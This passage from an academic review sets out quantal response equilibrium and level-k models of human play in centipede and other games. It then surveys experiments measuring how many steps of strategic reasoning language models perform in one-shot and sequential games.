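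At λ = 4, player 2 almost never makes the mistake at move 4, and player 1 nearly always takes at move 3. But the early pots are small, so mistakes there cost little. Passing at move 2 costs player 2 only 29 cents, and player 2 passes there 24 percent of the time. That is well above one in seven, so player 1 still does better by passing at move 1.

As precision (λ) increases, the chance of taking at move 1 first falls and then rises. It is 0.50 at λ = 0, 0.30 at λ = 1, 0.24 at λ = 2, 0.37 at λ = 4 and 0.85 at λ = 10. At low precision, passing is profitable against a careless opponent, and a small increase in precision helps player 1 notice this. More precision leads player 1 towards backward induction only once player 2 is careful enough at move 2.

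AQRE's predictions also depend on details that standard theory treats as irrelevant. If the screen at move 4 shows two identical "take" buttons and one "pass" button, the logit rule gives each button its own weight, so at λ = 1 the chance of taking rises from 0.83 to 0.91. Player 1 anticipates this and takes at move 3 with probability 0.57 instead of 0.46. McKelvey and Palfrey found that such predictions agreed with some results of a 1994 experiment by Andrew Schotter and colleagues, in which people played versions of a game that differed only in such details.

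### The units of precision

λ multiplies a payoff, so its value depends on the units of the payoffs. A λ of 1 per dollar is the same as a λ of 0.01 per cent. If an experimenter multiplies every payoff in the centipede game by four and λ stays at 1, every product of λ and a payoff is the same as with the original payoffs and λ = 4. The λ = 4 probabilities in the table therefore also describe players with λ = 1 in a game whose total pot runs from $2 to $32. Adding a fixed sum to every payoff changes nothing, because only differences matter.

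Two estimates of λ are therefore comparable only if they are in the same units. A fixed λ also implies that people choose more precisely when the stakes are higher. The evidence on this is mixed. Goeree and colleagues cite centipede experiments with potential payoffs in the thousands of dollars, in which people took more often than at ordinary stakes, though still far less often than backward induction predicts. But *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (Compte, 2025) cites a 2000 experiment by McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber in which rescaling all payoffs did not change how people played, which a fixed λ cannot explain.

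Compte instead lets each game determine its own precision, λ. He starts at λ = 0 and raises it in small steps. At each step, simulated players repeatedly adjust their choice probabilities to each other's latest ones. As long as this process settles down, players can learn more about what their actions are worth, and λ can rise further. When it stops settling down, λ has reached its limit for that game. Multiplying all payoffs by four divides the limiting λ by four and leaves predicted play unchanged, so the prediction doesn't depend on the units of the payoffs. The method also leaves no free parameter to fit. However, the prediction depends on how fast players are assumed to adjust, since slower adjustment is more stable and lets λ rise higher.

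### How well AQRE fits human centipede play

McKelvey and Palfrey fitted AQRE to all rounds of their centipede experiment. Their erratum (McKelvey and Palfrey, 2015) corrected the estimates for a second version of the model, in which a few players are altruists who always pass. The table compares both versions with the share of subjects who took at each move of the four-move game.

| Move | Times reached | Subjects who took | AQRE, λ = 1.70 | AQRE with 4% altruists, λ = 3.31 |
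|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 281 | 7.1% | 24.6% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 261 | 38.3% | 31.5% | 31.4% |
| 3 | 161 | 64.4% | 68.3% | 77.9% |
| 4 | 57 | 75.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |

AQRE reproduces the steep rise in taking from move 2 to move 4 with a single parameter, and its log-likelihood is −424.9. A model in which players follow backward induction but make uniformly random errors has a log-likelihood of −527.0, and it fits best when every player takes or passes with equal probability at every move. Both models include random errors, but players expect each other's errors and respond to them only in AQRE.

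AQRE fails at move 1, where it predicts a chance of taking above 23 percent at every value of λ, but only 7 percent of the subjects took. Adding 4 percent altruists almost closes this gap and raises the log-likelihood to −402.5, a large gain for one extra parameter. Noise alone can explain why the rate of taking rises, but not why almost everyone passes at the start. McKelvey and Palfrey's 1998 conclusion, that AQRE could account for behaviour they had previously put down to altruism, is therefore only partly right. The better fit doesn't prove that the extra players are altruists, since players who always pass for any other reason would have the same effect in the model.

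The six-move game shows the same problem more clearly. Two of 281 first movers took at move 1, whereas AQRE predicts that 24 percent would. The best-fitting λ is 0.61, with a confidence range of 0.55 to 0.64, compared with 1.54 to 1.87 in the four-move game. McKelvey and Palfrey used the same currency and kind of game for both, so units cannot explain why one estimate is nearly three times the other. But the six-move game has larger final pots, and the estimates would differ in this direction if people's precision per dollar falls as the stakes rise.

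### Whether QRE can fit anything

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, argued that a good fit may be very weak evidence for QRE. In the general form of QRE, a random disturbance with a mean of zero is added to the payoff of each action, and the player chooses the action with the highest total. The logit rule follows if all the disturbances are independent draws from one particular distribution. Haile and colleagues proved that if the disturbances are instead allowed to be independent but differently distributed, or identically distributed but not independent, QRE can exactly match any behaviour in any single simultaneous-move game, as long as people choose every action at least occasionally.

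The proof uses a construction that also works for a single decision, such as move 4 of the centipede game. Passing there costs player 2 $1.60. Suppose the disturbance to passing is +$2 with probability 0.9 and −$18 with probability 0.1, and taking has no disturbance. The mean disturbance is zero, as the theory requires. But 90 percent of the time, passing looks 40 cents better than taking, so player 2 passes. A researcher who is free to choose the disturbances can fit any rate of passing, and so learns nothing from the fit.

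Goeree and colleagues reply that virtually nobody uses QRE in this way. Applications assume independent and identically distributed disturbances, as in the standard statistical models of individual choice. Under that assumption, people choose better actions more often and equally good actions equally often. Haile and colleagues accept that the logit form has testable content, although how much depends on the game. In a symmetric game with two actions, it may exclude very little. With three actions, it restricts a player's choice probabilities to a curve, often a single one, within a two-dimensional region. In the four-move centipede game, logit AQRE has one parameter that determines the rate of taking at all four moves, so data can contradict it, as the subjects' 7 percent rate at move 1 does.

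Goeree, Holt and Palfrey also answered an early draft of the objection in 2005 by defining regular QRE. It places four conditions directly on choice probabilities and does not mention disturbances:

- Every action has some chance of being chosen.
- Choice probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- An action becomes more likely if its own expected payoff rises and nothing else changes.
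- An action with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower expected payoff.

Researchers can check the last condition without estimating λ. In the four-move data, it holds at moves 1, 2 and 4 but seems to fail at move 3. Player 2 passed at move 4 about a quarter of the time, so passing at move 3 was worth $2.18 on average, while taking was worth $1.60. Player 1 still took 64 percent of the time. This evidence is not strong, because it rests on 14 passes among the 57 players who reached move 4, and eight passes would have made the two actions about equally good. The data also pool ten rounds in which behaviour was changing. But if the pattern is real, no value of λ could produce it, and neither could any other regular QRE.

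Haile and colleagues recommend testing QRE across games, assuming the same distribution of disturbances in all of them. With two actions, the experimenter changes the payoffs, uses the opponents' observed behaviour to calculate how each action's expected payoff has changed, and checks whether people choose the relatively improved action at least as often as before. Haile and colleagues also derive a version for any number of actions.

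QRE has a mixed record on tests that hold λ fixed. In *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, Noti (2021) used a single value, λ = 1.05, for all the two-by-two games that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura ran with human subjects in 2008. She hid one payoff at a time and inferred it from how people played, and her estimates were more accurate with QRE than with Nash equilibrium. But Haile and colleagues list several studies in which a fixed λ did badly. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey formally rejected a fixed λ in their auction data in 2002, and Camerer, Ho and Chong found in 2004 that a fixed λ predicted poorly across their games. Other researchers had estimated a new λ for each treatment, which makes the test much weaker.

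### Combining noise with limited reasoning

In QRE, players have correct beliefs about each other but choose unreliably, while level-k players choose reliably based on beliefs that can be wrong. People could easily make both kinds of error, and several models allow for this.

Quantal cognitive hierarchy keeps the levels and beliefs of the cognitive hierarchy model but replaces best response with the logit rule. Players know that the levels below them also choose noisily. The simplest version has two parameters, the mean level τ and a precision λ shared by every level above 0.

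In 2009, Brian Rogers, Thomas Palfrey and Colin Camerer combined the two families by starting from QRE and letting players differ in precision. In heterogeneous QRE, each player has their own λ, and everyone knows the distribution of λ in the population, so beliefs are correct on average. In truncated QRE, players can imagine only opponents with a lower λ than their own, so everyone underestimates how carefully the others choose. Truncated QRE can approximate the cognitive hierarchy as closely as one likes. If the possible values of λ start at zero and are far apart, the lowest type chooses at random and each higher type almost exactly best-responds to the types below. This helps explain why level-k and quantal-response models are hard to tell apart in data, since a low level and a low precision both describe someone who is not very good at the game.

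Lin added logit choice to the dynamic cognitive hierarchy in 2023, and Hu and colleagues tested the combined model on their six centipede games. The plain dynamic cognitive hierarchy predicted that players would stop later when they named a stopping point, but not which games would show the largest delay. The combined model explained the differences between games and fitted the data better than either AQRE or the dynamic cognitive hierarchy alone. This is probably the most direct evidence that people in sequential games both choose noisily and misjudge each other.

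The Quantal Hierarchy model of Evans and Prokopenko assumes that reasoning gets harder the further ahead a player looks. A player applies precision β to the current choice, βγ to the next, βγ² to the one after, and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ = 1 and players have no initial leaning towards any action, the model reduces to logit AQRE. If γ is below 1, the player expects later choices to be noisier than the current one. In the four-move centipede game, the best-fitting values were β = 12.4 and γ = 0.22. A player at move 1 therefore chooses with a precision of 12.4 per dollar, but expects a precision of 2.7 at move 2, 0.6 at move 3 and 0.13 at move 4. Player 1 thus expects player 2 to take at move 4 only 55 percent of the time, and so has good reason to pass.

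Evans and Prokopenko repeatedly fitted each model to half of the data for a game and measured its prediction error on the other half.

| Model | Four-move centipede | Six-move centipede |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal Hierarchy | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| AQRE | 0.61 | 1.12 |
| Cognitive hierarchy | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Level-k | 1.77 | 1.95 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.72 | 2.84 |

The level-k result is weaker evidence against level-k models than it looks, because this version assigned one level to the whole population, and the best single level was usually 0. The Quantal Hierarchy model has one more parameter than AQRE, but testing on held-out data guards against rewarding it just for flexibility. The test does not show that the parameters carry over to other games, and between the four-move and six-move games β rose to 19.1 and γ fell to 0.14.

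Evans and Prokopenko ran the same comparison on human bargaining data that Ken Binmore and colleagues published in 2002. In one game, player 1 asked for a share of 100 units. Player 2 could refuse and make a counteroffer, but any agreement they then reached was worth only a fraction D of its original value. When D was 0.9, backward induction predicted that player 1 would ask for only 10, because player 2 could get about 89 by refusing. Nobody asked for so little. The Quantal Hierarchy model's error was 0.040 and AQRE's was 0.084. The gap narrowed as D fell, and the two errors were equal at D = 0.3. A bargainer who doubts that the other side will use a strong position can sensibly ask for more, but AQRE can represent little of that doubt because it gives every move the same precision.

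The largest comparison of the two families covers simultaneous-move games. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, pooled ten data sets containing 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. They fitted each model to nine tenths of the games and tested it on the rest. QRE predicted better than level-k and the cognitive hierarchy in about half of the data sets and worse in the others, including the pooled set. Quantal level-k, a five-parameter model that combines levels with logit noise, generally predicted best.

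The fitted parameters of the quantal level-k model suggested that it could be simplified. With payoffs measured in cents, level-2 players seemed to think that level-1 players had a precision of 0.05, when the model's estimate of their actual precision was 0.16. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that the model was approximating a cognitive hierarchy, because a mixture of level-1 players and random level-0 players resembles a population of very noisy level-1 players. The two-parameter quantal cognitive hierarchy model they tried next predicted slightly better than the five-parameter quantal level-k model. Its typical estimates were τ = 1.12 and λ = 0.20, which imply that about a third of people choose at random.

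Even with this much data, it is difficult to distinguish players who choose at random from players who reason but make errors. In the plain level-k model with evenly spread errors, the estimated share of level-0 players could be anywhere from 1 to 42 percent, because an error looks the same as a level-0 choice. The logit rule helps because it makes errors less likely the more payoff they lose, whereas level-0 players ignore payoffs.

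The precision estimate also transfers poorly between models and games. A λ of 0.20 with payoffs in cents is equivalent to 20 with payoffs in dollars, about twelve times the AQRE estimate for the four-move centipede game. If everyone in that game had a precision of 20 per dollar and correct beliefs, AQRE would predict that 98 percent of first movers take immediately.

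## How many steps language models reason about an opponent

Experimenters have to infer a player's level from its moves, which works only if players at different levels move differently. Most attempts to measure a language model's level use one-shot games, in which everyone chooses once and at the same time, because researchers can design these games so that players at different levels choose differently. One-shot games involve no looking ahead, so applying the results to sequential games requires a further inference.

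### Games that tell the levels apart

Zhang and Sarkar (2026) turn this requirement into a definition in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*. Let a(k) be the move of a level-k player. A game distinguishes the levels up to K if a(j) ≠ a(k) for every two different levels j and k from 0 to K. The four-move centipede game distinguishes levels poorly because neighbouring levels often choose the same move. In any game with finitely many moves, K has an upper limit because the sequence of best responses must eventually repeat a move.

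Their example of a game that fails is dividing a pool of items, say three books and two hats. Each player demands a bundle, and both get what they asked for if the pool can cover both demands. Suppose level 0 asks for two books. Level 1 does best to ask for everything else, one book and two hats. Level 2 then asks for the remaining two books, as level 0 did. This happens whatever level 0 asks for, as long as every item is worth something to both players. The example simplifies a negotiation game that Yadong Zhang and colleagues used in 2025 to test a prompting method called K-Level Reasoning.

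Zhang and Sarkar built four games that do separate the levels.

| Game | Rules | Moves from level 0 upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | Choose a number from 50 to 70 and receive it, plus 24 if it is exactly 2 below the opponent's, or 8 if it is exactly 1 below | 70, 68, 66, … 50 |
| All-pay auction | Bid from 0 to 10 for a prize of 12; both players pay their bids, and a tie splits the prize | 0, 1, 2, … 10 |
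| Nash demand | Demand from 1 to 20; if the demands total 20 or less, both players get theirs; otherwise the lower demand gets 80 percent of its amount and the other gets nothing | 20, 19, 18, … 11, 9 |
| Ring 11–20 | Five players in a ring choose from 1 to 20 and receive their number, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's, plus 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 |

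In the first three games, the moves change by a constant step at almost every level. A model could therefore find level 9's move by continuing the pattern, without working through nine best responses. This shortcut fails in the ring game, where continuing the pattern 20, 17, 14, 11 gives 8. The best response to neighbours who choose 11 is 18, which earns a payoff of 21, compared with a payoff of 18 for choosing 8.

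### When the prompt states the opponent's level

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B against opponents at levels 0 to 9. The correct move is always one level above the opponent, so the target depths ran from 1 to 10. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves but had no other information about the opponent. Each model played every combination of game and opponent 20 times in each condition. The table gives the percentage of trials with the correct move, first with the level stated and then with past moves only.

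| Model | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49 / 81 | 54 / 14 | 49 / 2 | 41 / 61 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91 / 91 | 93 / 10 | 84 / 1 | 86 / 64 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89 / 90 | 88 / 14 | 88 / 3 | 71 / 66 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 90 / 81 | 91 / 18 | 87 / 1 | 87 / 55 |

When the level was stated, three of the models were right in most trials of every game. Sonnet was right only about half the time, but it came within one level of the target in at least 91 percent of trials in each game. At target depths of 5 or more, it usually stopped one level short.

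Sonnet's chains of reasoning were too short, although each best response in them was correct. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, read each written chain and extracted the moves it listed for successive levels. For example, a level-5 opponent in the modified 11–20 game chooses 60, and the best response is 58. A player who stops one step early expects the opponent to choose 62 and so chooses 60, the best response to 62. In all four models, the move nearly always matched the expectation in the written reasoning.

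Sonnet's errors begin with level-4 opponents, where the wording of the prompt changes. For levels 0 to 3, the prompt described the opponent's thinking in ordinary language, such as a "basic strategic thinker" with certain assumptions about the other player. From level 4 on, it named the level and gave the general rule. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the wording from that of depth. Sonnet seems more likely to have miscounted than to have reached a limit, since its answers stayed one step behind the target instead of stopping at some maximum. Gemma's accuracy fell only at depths 9 and 10, which looks more like a real limit.

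### When the model sees only past moves

Zhang and Sarkar generated the opponents' past moves with the logit rule, which makes them noisy, at precisions of 1, 3 and 10. They first rescaled the payoffs in each game to run from 0 to 1. Level-0 opponents moved at random. The table above uses precision 10, at which the opponent's level is easiest to infer from its past moves. Accuracy was lower at the other two precisions.

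Even at precision 10, accuracy was at most 18 percent in the all-pay auction and below 3 percent in the Nash demand game. Zhang and Sarkar conclude that inferring an opponent's level from its play is much harder for the models than reasoning from a stated level. But much of the drop comes from their scoring, which counts a move as correct only if it is the best response to the opponent's most likely move, even though a noisy opponent often makes a different move.

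In the Nash demand game, for example, a level-1 opponent demands 19 about 41 percent of the time and usually demands a little less otherwise. The move counted as correct, 18, earns an average of 5.9 because it almost always earns nothing when the opponent demands 18 or less. A demand of 15 earns about 10.5. The gap is larger against a random level-0 opponent, where the "correct" demand of 19 earns 1.7 and a demand of 10 earns 9.

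The payoffs and the logit rule are enough to calculate what a player who knew the opponent's exact probabilities would have scored by maximizing expected payoff.

| Game | Payoff-maximizing player | The four models |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 80% | 81–91% |
| All-pay auction | 10% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand | 0% | 1–3% |
| Ring 11–20 | 44% | 55–66% |

In the all-pay auction, the best bid against opponents at levels 1 to 8 is one higher than the bid that counts as correct. A payoff-maximizing player would therefore come within one level of the target in 90 percent of trials, and the models did so in 78 to 90 percent. In the modified 11–20 game, the "correct" choice against level-9 opponents is 50, which earns 68.3 on average, whereas choosing 70 guarantees 70. The models chose 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back on the level-0 move, but it could also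 reflect the higher payoff.

The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the models misjudged their opponents. At precision 10, the opponent moves that the models predicted in writing closely followed the opponents' true levels. In the two-player games, the models seem to have allowed for the opponent's noise, as players in quantal response models do. In the ring game, they scored higher than the payoff-maximizing player, so there they must have responded to the most common past move more often than was profitable.

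Models also scored higher when their reasoning mentioned that the opponent might be thinking about them. DeepSeek reasoned this way in 66 percent of trials and was right in 21 percent of those, compared with 10 percent of the rest. Sonnet did so in only 6 percent of trials and was right in 40 percent of those, compared with 19 percent of the rest. The comparison pools games of very different difficulty, so it does not show that this reasoning caused the higher scores.

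Other evidence suggests that models have trouble working out what an opponent is doing. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) tested six language models on text versions of rock-paper-scissors and Prisoner's Dilemma experiments originally run with people. Models trained to reason step by step did better than general models when analysis alone was enough to find the best move, but they struggled to infer the opponent's strategy and adapt to it.

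### The depth models choose for themselves

When the prompt doesn't specify the opponent's level, the model must decide how deeply to reason. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, collected 100 independent sets of answers from each model in three kinds of game and compared them with human data. The first was Nagel's guessing game, or beauty contest, with groups of 11 unless stated otherwise. In the second, a two-player guessing game, each player tries to match a given multiple of the other's guess. For example, if the opponent guesses between 100 and 500 and the player's target is half that guess, a level-1 player assumes an average guess of 300 and chooses 150. The third was the original 11–20 game, in which players receive the number they choose, plus 20 if it is exactly one below the opponent's. A level-0 player chooses 20, a level-1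 player chooses 19, and so on.

The table shows Kader and Lee's estimates of τ, the mean level in the Poisson cognitive hierarchy model.

| Player | Beauty contest, 2/3 of average | Same, 2 players | Beauty contest, 4/3 of average | Two-player guessing | 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.87 | 0.00 | excluded | 0.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.17 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | excluded | 0.00 |
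| o1-preview | 4.42 | 7.09 | 0.95 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 4.00 | 2.33 | 0.00 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2.46 | 1.86 | 0.00 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| Human subjects | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

Kader and Lee conclude that the three reasoning models, which produce a long chain of thought before answering, are more sophisticated than the other three and often more sophisticated than people. That holds in the beauty contest with a target of two thirds and in two-player guessing. They excluded GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 from the two-player guessing results because those models could not find best responses. In the 11–20 game, people were much more sophisticated than the reasoning models.

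A model's estimated level varies so much between games that it is hard to assign the model a single level. For o1-preview, the estimate ranges from 0.95 to 7.09. The highest value comes from the two-player beauty contest, where the lower number always wins, so choosing 0 can never lose. A player who notices this needs no beliefs about the opponent, so the estimate of 7.09 doesn't mean that o1-preview took seven steps of reasoning.

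Some estimates also fit the data poorly. The human estimate in the standard beauty contest is zero, although human subjects are usually a mixture of levels 0, 1 and 2. The 95 percent interval for Claude Sonnet 4 in that game runs from 0.00 to 4.23. In the 11–20 game, Gemini 2.0 gave many high-level answers, but its answers formed more than one cluster. A Poisson distribution cannot reproduce multiple clusters, and the best-fitting τ was only 1.

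*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) finds lower levels. It had six language models play 15 small matrix games against each other, and fitted a level-k model with errors and a Poisson cognitive hierarchy, using only levels 0 to 3. The estimated mean levels ran from 0.66 for DeepSeek-V3 to 1.13 for Llama 3.1 70B in the level-k model, and from 0.44 for Qwen-max to 1.25 for GPT-4o in the cognitive hierarchy. The prompt required a single number with no other text, so these estimates describe models that could not reason in writing.

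Liu and colleagues report that a model's level hardly changed from one opponent to another, and take this as a sign that their method is robust. But the basic prompt contained only the rules and the round number, so a model could not know whom it was playing. The games also separate levels poorly. In a two-by-two game, at least two of levels 1, 2 and 3 must choose the same action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so every level above 0 defects, and a model that cooperates can only be classified as level 0 or as making errors.

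When models could first discuss the game with another copy of themselves, the estimated level fell for five of the six. For GPT-4o mini, it fell from 0.61 to 0.05 in the Poisson version. Liu and colleagues suggest that the conversation made the models more cooperative. If so, the lower estimates partly reflect a change in the models' goals and are weak evidence of how deeply they reasoned.

### What a model can do and what it chooses to do

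Zhang and Sarkar's prompt specified the opponent's level, so their experiment measured how many steps a model can carry out on request, while Kader and Lee estimated how many it takes when the prompt doesn't specify a number. Claude Sonnet 4 had an estimated τ of zero in the 11–20 game, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within one level of the target in 99 percent of trials in the modified version. The models differ, and the games differ slightly, but the gap is too large to treat Sonnet 4's estimate as a limit on ability.

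A prompt can also set the depth directly, and researchers were doing this before they began estimating levels. In *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023), Kanishk Gandhi, Dorsa Sadigh and Noah Goodman chained several calls to a model. One call predicted the opponent's action and the next worked out the best response to it, which together made a level-2 player. Putting both steps into a single prompt also worked well. K-Level Reasoning applied the same idea to guessing, auction and negotiation games, prompting a model to reason recursively about the other players. When such an agent behaves like level 2, its level depends on the program around the model as much as on the model itself.

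Reasoning more steps improves play only when the opponent reasons nearly as many. In the beauty contest, a player who chooses 0 because everyone should reason to the end will usually lose to someone who correctly guesses that most people stop after a step or two. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, therefore define strategic thinking as forming coherent beliefs about the other players, evaluating the available actions, and choosing on the basis of those beliefs. By that standard, a player who expects a level-1 opponent and answers at level 2 is no worse a strategist than one who answers at level 9.

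To predict how an agent will negotiate, a company needs to know how many steps the agent reasons about its opponent under the prompt it will be given. The maximum number of steps the agent can reason also matters, because an opponent or a new instruction might lead it to reason that far.

### Recalling solutions or computing them

Textbooks and research papers often discuss the beauty contest, the 11–20 game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a model trained on them could give the answer of a high-level reasoner without working through the steps. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) builds a theory on this possibility. It describes human behaviour as a standard theoretical prediction plus a deviation δ, which arises because people can do only limited computation. In this theory, a language model that has seen the solution to a famous game retrieves it without reaching that limit,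 so its δ should be about zero.

Teo accepts that reasoning models compute while they answer, but he argues that their depth of reasoning depends on their computing budget and the length of text they can process, whereas limited working memory and attention hold people to one or two steps. He therefore expects people's deviations to behave differently from models'. For example, he predicts that a person's deviation will stay much the same when an experimenter rewords the game, while an answer that a model has pieced together from its training text will shift. He also proposes checking whether deviations lean in one direction and whether they depend on who the opponent is and on the player's own earlier moves. He has not yet run these tests.

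The Prisoner's Dilemma is a problem for this theory. Almost every textbook gives defection as the solution of the one-shot game, so models should defect. But Teo's own survey includes a 2023 experiment by Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for people. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) found that Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated every time when the prompt named the game and asked for a direct answer. They also translated the models' internal states into the answer each layer would have given. The models leaned towards defecting through about the first three quarters of the layers, then switched to cooperating, so a model can apparently represent the textbook solution without playing it.

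Altering a familiar game is a more direct test of recall. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the payoffs and labels in the Prisoner's Dilemma and rock-paper-scissors. Models kept playing the familiar strategy after the changes had moved the equilibrium. Kader and Lee's results for the beauty contest with a target of 4/3 of the average also suggest reliance on recall. Levels 1 and 2 choose 67 and 89, and level 3 reaches the equilibrium of 100, so reaching equilibrium takes fewer steps than in the usual version. All six models answered questions about the rules and best responses correctly, yet five had an estimated τ of zero. Kader and Lee suspect that the training texts mostly cover versions in which the choices get lower at each level.

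Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested Qwen3.5-9B on unfamiliar games. They randomly generated two-player zero-sum games and asked the model for both players' equilibrium probabilities. An answer succeeded if the players' combined gain from switching to best responses, divided by twice the range of payoffs, was below 0.10. The model had four attempts at each game, and the best one counted. It succeeded on all the named textbook games, but on only 34 percent of the random games with two actions per player, 18 percent with three and 2 percent with five. Adding three solved examples to the prompt reduced success on the random two-action games to 10 percent.

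This is strong evidence that success on famous games does not imply a general ability to compute equilibria. It is weaker evidence about the strongest models, or even about how well this one can reason. Qwen3.5-9B is a small model, and the prompt required the probabilities in a fixed data format. Nearly everyone who can solve a random five-by-five game on paper would fail without writing out the steps. Qwen3-32B, a larger model, produced a valid answer only 8 percent of the time, and Nie and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a test of its reasoning.

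Nie and colleagues reduced the model's weakness by training it on solved games with two or three actions, which raised its success rate on unfamiliar games with five actions to 61 percent. Its answers stayed nearly as good when the researchers reordered the table's rows and columns, so the model had not merely learned which positions to favour.

The best evidence for computation in larger models is the ring game that Zhang and Sarkar invented for their experiment. Its sequence of moves cannot be predicted from its first few terms. Three of the four models still made the correct move in 71 to 87 percent of trials when they knew the opponent's level, and they are very unlikely to have recalled those answers. They may have recalled the method, since the level-k model appears in many textbooks and the prompt explained it for opponents at level 4 and above. But applying a known method to a new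 case is what people normally mean by reasoning, and it is enough to make level-k predictions worth testing on such models.

New games will not stay new to models once researchers publish them. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a program that generates two-player betting games on demand, so each evaluation can use games that no model has seen.

### What level 0 could mean for a language model

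All these estimates depend on an assumption about level 0. Zhang and Sarkar derive level-0 play by treating every bonus as guaranteed, so that a player who ignores the opponent picks the number with the highest basic payoff, which is 70 in the modified 11–20 game. But they generated the past moves of level-0 opponents at random, so "level 0" describes two different players in the two halves of the experiment.

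If level 0 chose at random throughout, the estimated depths would change. In the modified 11–20 game, the best response to a random opponent is 70, which would become the level-1 move. Every later move would shift up one level, so a model that chose 58 would be level 7 instead of level 6. In the Nash demand game, the best response to a random opponent is 10, and the best response to 10 is also 10. Every level above 0 would then make the same move, so depth could not be estimated from the game. Whether a game distinguishes the levels therefore depends on the assumed level-0 move as well as on the rules.

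The assumption that a level-0 player chooses at random fits language models poorly, because their answers barely vary at a low sampling temperature and they can favour particular labels. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) renamed the options in rock-paper-scissors because models tend to pick "1" more often than "2" or "3", and have similar biases with the usual names. A model that picks the first option because of such a bias is not reasoning about its opponent, but in many games its answers would match those of a player at some higher level.

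A language model's immediate answer may also reflect a social habit. The three models that always cooperated in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's experiment did not choose at random, and their cooperation was not a best response to any belief about the other player's move. If they behaved the same way in a centipede game, they would pass at every move, as level 0 does in Ho and Su's model but not in Lin and Palfrey's. Experimenters should therefore measure level 0 before fitting either model to language models, for example by asking each language model for an immediate answer with the labels shuffled and the payoffs varied. This would only approximate level 0, because the internal states that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos examined leaned towards the equilibrium action before the language models gave their immediate, cooperative answers.

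## Whether language models look ahead in games of several rounds

In a sequential game, a player's depth of reasoning can mean its foresight, which is how many moves ahead it works out, or its level, which is the number of layers in its beliefs about the other player. The two can differ, since even a level-1 player in the centipede game looks ahead to the end. One-shot games can show at most a language model's level, so measuring its foresight requires games with several moves.

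### Mistakes that no belief can justify

*Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* (Rampal, 2020) uses a race game to separate foresight from beliefs about the opponent. Two people take turns removing 1, 2 or 3 items from a box of nine, and whoever removes the last item loses. The second mover can always win by removing 4 minus the number the first mover just took, which leaves five items and then one. Departing from this strategy can never help, whatever the player believes about the opponent, so Rampal counts any move that gives up a winning position as a mistake.

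Players at every level above 0 play this race perfectly, and a level-0 player who removes items at random makes mistakes about equally often at every stage. Rampal's subjects, however, made far fewer mistakes near the end. In a version with 13 items, they made mistakes 21 percent of the time with 10 to 12 items left, 5 percent with 6 to 8 left, and 0.8 percent with 2 to 4 left. Limited foresight explains this pattern, because a player who sees only a move or two ahead has to guess until the game is almost over.

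Agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE) also predicts fewer mistakes near the end of a game, because an opponent may fail to exploit an early mistake. But the decline it predicts is more gradual than the one observed. At the precision Rampal estimated for inexperienced players in the nine-item race, a second mover facing a similar opponent would make a mistake about 20 percent of the time with six to eight items left, 15 percent with three or four, and 8 percent with two. The corresponding rates for inexperienced players in their first four rounds were 14 to 24 percent, 4 to 6 percent and zero.

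Beliefs about the opponent matter only before the race, when each player asks to go first or second. Winning pays 500 units to a first mover and 200 to a second mover, and losing pays 50. A first mover can win only if the second mover makes a mistake, so going first is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above one in three. After twelve practice rounds against each other, only 3 percent of the trained players asked to go first. Significantly more asked to go first when Rampal told them that their opponent was new to the game. In a second experiment, trained players also asked to go first more often after seeing the opponent lose a similar race against a computer. Players who could see to the end of the race were therefore exploiting their opponents' limited foresight.

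Rampal compared a limited-foresight model with the two older families. The table gives the log-likelihoods.

| Model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited foresight | −924.3 | −944.2 |
| Level-k, no level-0 players | −947.1 | −1,111.9 |
| Level-k, with random level-0 players | −941.2 | −969.9 |
| AQRE | −949.1 | −1,488.8 |

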